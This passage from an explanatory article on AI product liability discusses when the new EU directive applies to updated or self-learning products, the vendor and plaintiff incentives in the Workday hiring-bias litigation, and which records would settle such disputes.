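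Which law applies can also depend on whether an updated product still counts as the old one. The previous directive, from 1985, still covers products already on the market. Under the new directive's preamble, a substantially modified product counts as newly supplied at the time of the modification, even if the change came from a software update or the system's continued learning. A notes tool first sold in 2025 would therefore probably come under the new rules once an update substantially modified it.

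The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to private property and loss of private data. It doesn't cover purely financial loss or discrimination. A client who loses money because of the contract assistant has no claim under it, and neither would a job applicant in Mobley's position. All three of the vendor's products contain the same model, but the notes tool is the most likely to lead to a claim.

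### One system in advertisements, several in court

Vendors benefit from presenting their products as one system when selling them, because customers then credit each product with the others' record. In a lawsuit, vendors are usually better off if the products count as separate systems, because fewer people can sue together and a fault in one product doesn't count against the rest. IBM separated its two cancer projects after one failed, and reviewers of Microsoft's advertising objected to the use of "Copilot" for features with different abilities.

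Workday's website promised customers "AI- and ML-driven job recommendations" from a shared "skills intelligence foundation". When the company argued in court that it does not recommend applicants, Judge Lin quoted the website in rejecting the argument. HR Dive wrote that Workday tried to distinguish its products from one another to limit the size of the group. Workday has published a fact sheet that mentions its bias testing but has kept the test data from the plaintiffs. Judge Beeler held that mentioning the tests outside the lawsuit did not waive confidentiality.

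Plaintiffs have the opposite incentive, since counting the deployments as one system gives them a larger group and stronger statistics. Vendors sometimes prefer a count of fewer systems too. Under the new directive, a manufacturer may prefer to say that an updated product is still the old one, so that the usual ten-year limit on claims runs from the original sale.

A vendor's incentive to count its product as one system or as many doesn't make either count false. Workday could truthfully advertise that its features share a platform and also say that they use different algorithms. A vendor is open to objection if it uses test results from one feature to sell another and then, after something goes wrong, denies that the two are related.

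### Records that would settle these disputes

Most of these disputes turn on facts that someone could have recorded at the time.

| Question | Useful record | Who is likely to have it |
|---|---|---|
| Did the AI score this person? | Dates when each feature was on, and every score | The vendor stores it, but the customer may control access |
| Did the score affect the decision? | What the recruiter saw, and when they rejected the application | Customer |
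| Do two features share a fault? | Model versions, sources of training data and shared components | Vendor or its suppliers |
| Who introduced the fault? | A history of changes, with the organisation that made each one | Vendor and customer |

In Mobley's case, these records are scattered between Workday and its customers. Workday can see which customers turned on its AI features, and it told the court that it could find an applicant's Candidate Skills Match score if the customer agreed. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Notice of Tentative Ruling* (2025) describes a procedure in which an outside administrator compares the employers each person applied to with Workday's list of customers that used the features. The parties then ask the matching customers what the AI recommended. At the final stage, the plaintiffs have to show that the AI did not recommend them.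 Missing records therefore hurt the applicants, who had no control over what Workday or its customers kept.

The EU directive puts more of that risk on companies. A court can order a manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and if the manufacturer doesn't, the court presumes that the product was defective. The manufacturer can try to disprove this, but that would be difficult for a vendor that can't say which model version a clinic was using in March.

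Contracts could prevent much of the argument by stating who keeps each record and for how long, and who must produce it after a complaint. The retention period matters a great deal for hiring tools. The age-discrimination collective in Mobley's case covers applications going back to September 2020, so an employer that deleted its logs after two years would have lost the earliest records before he sued.
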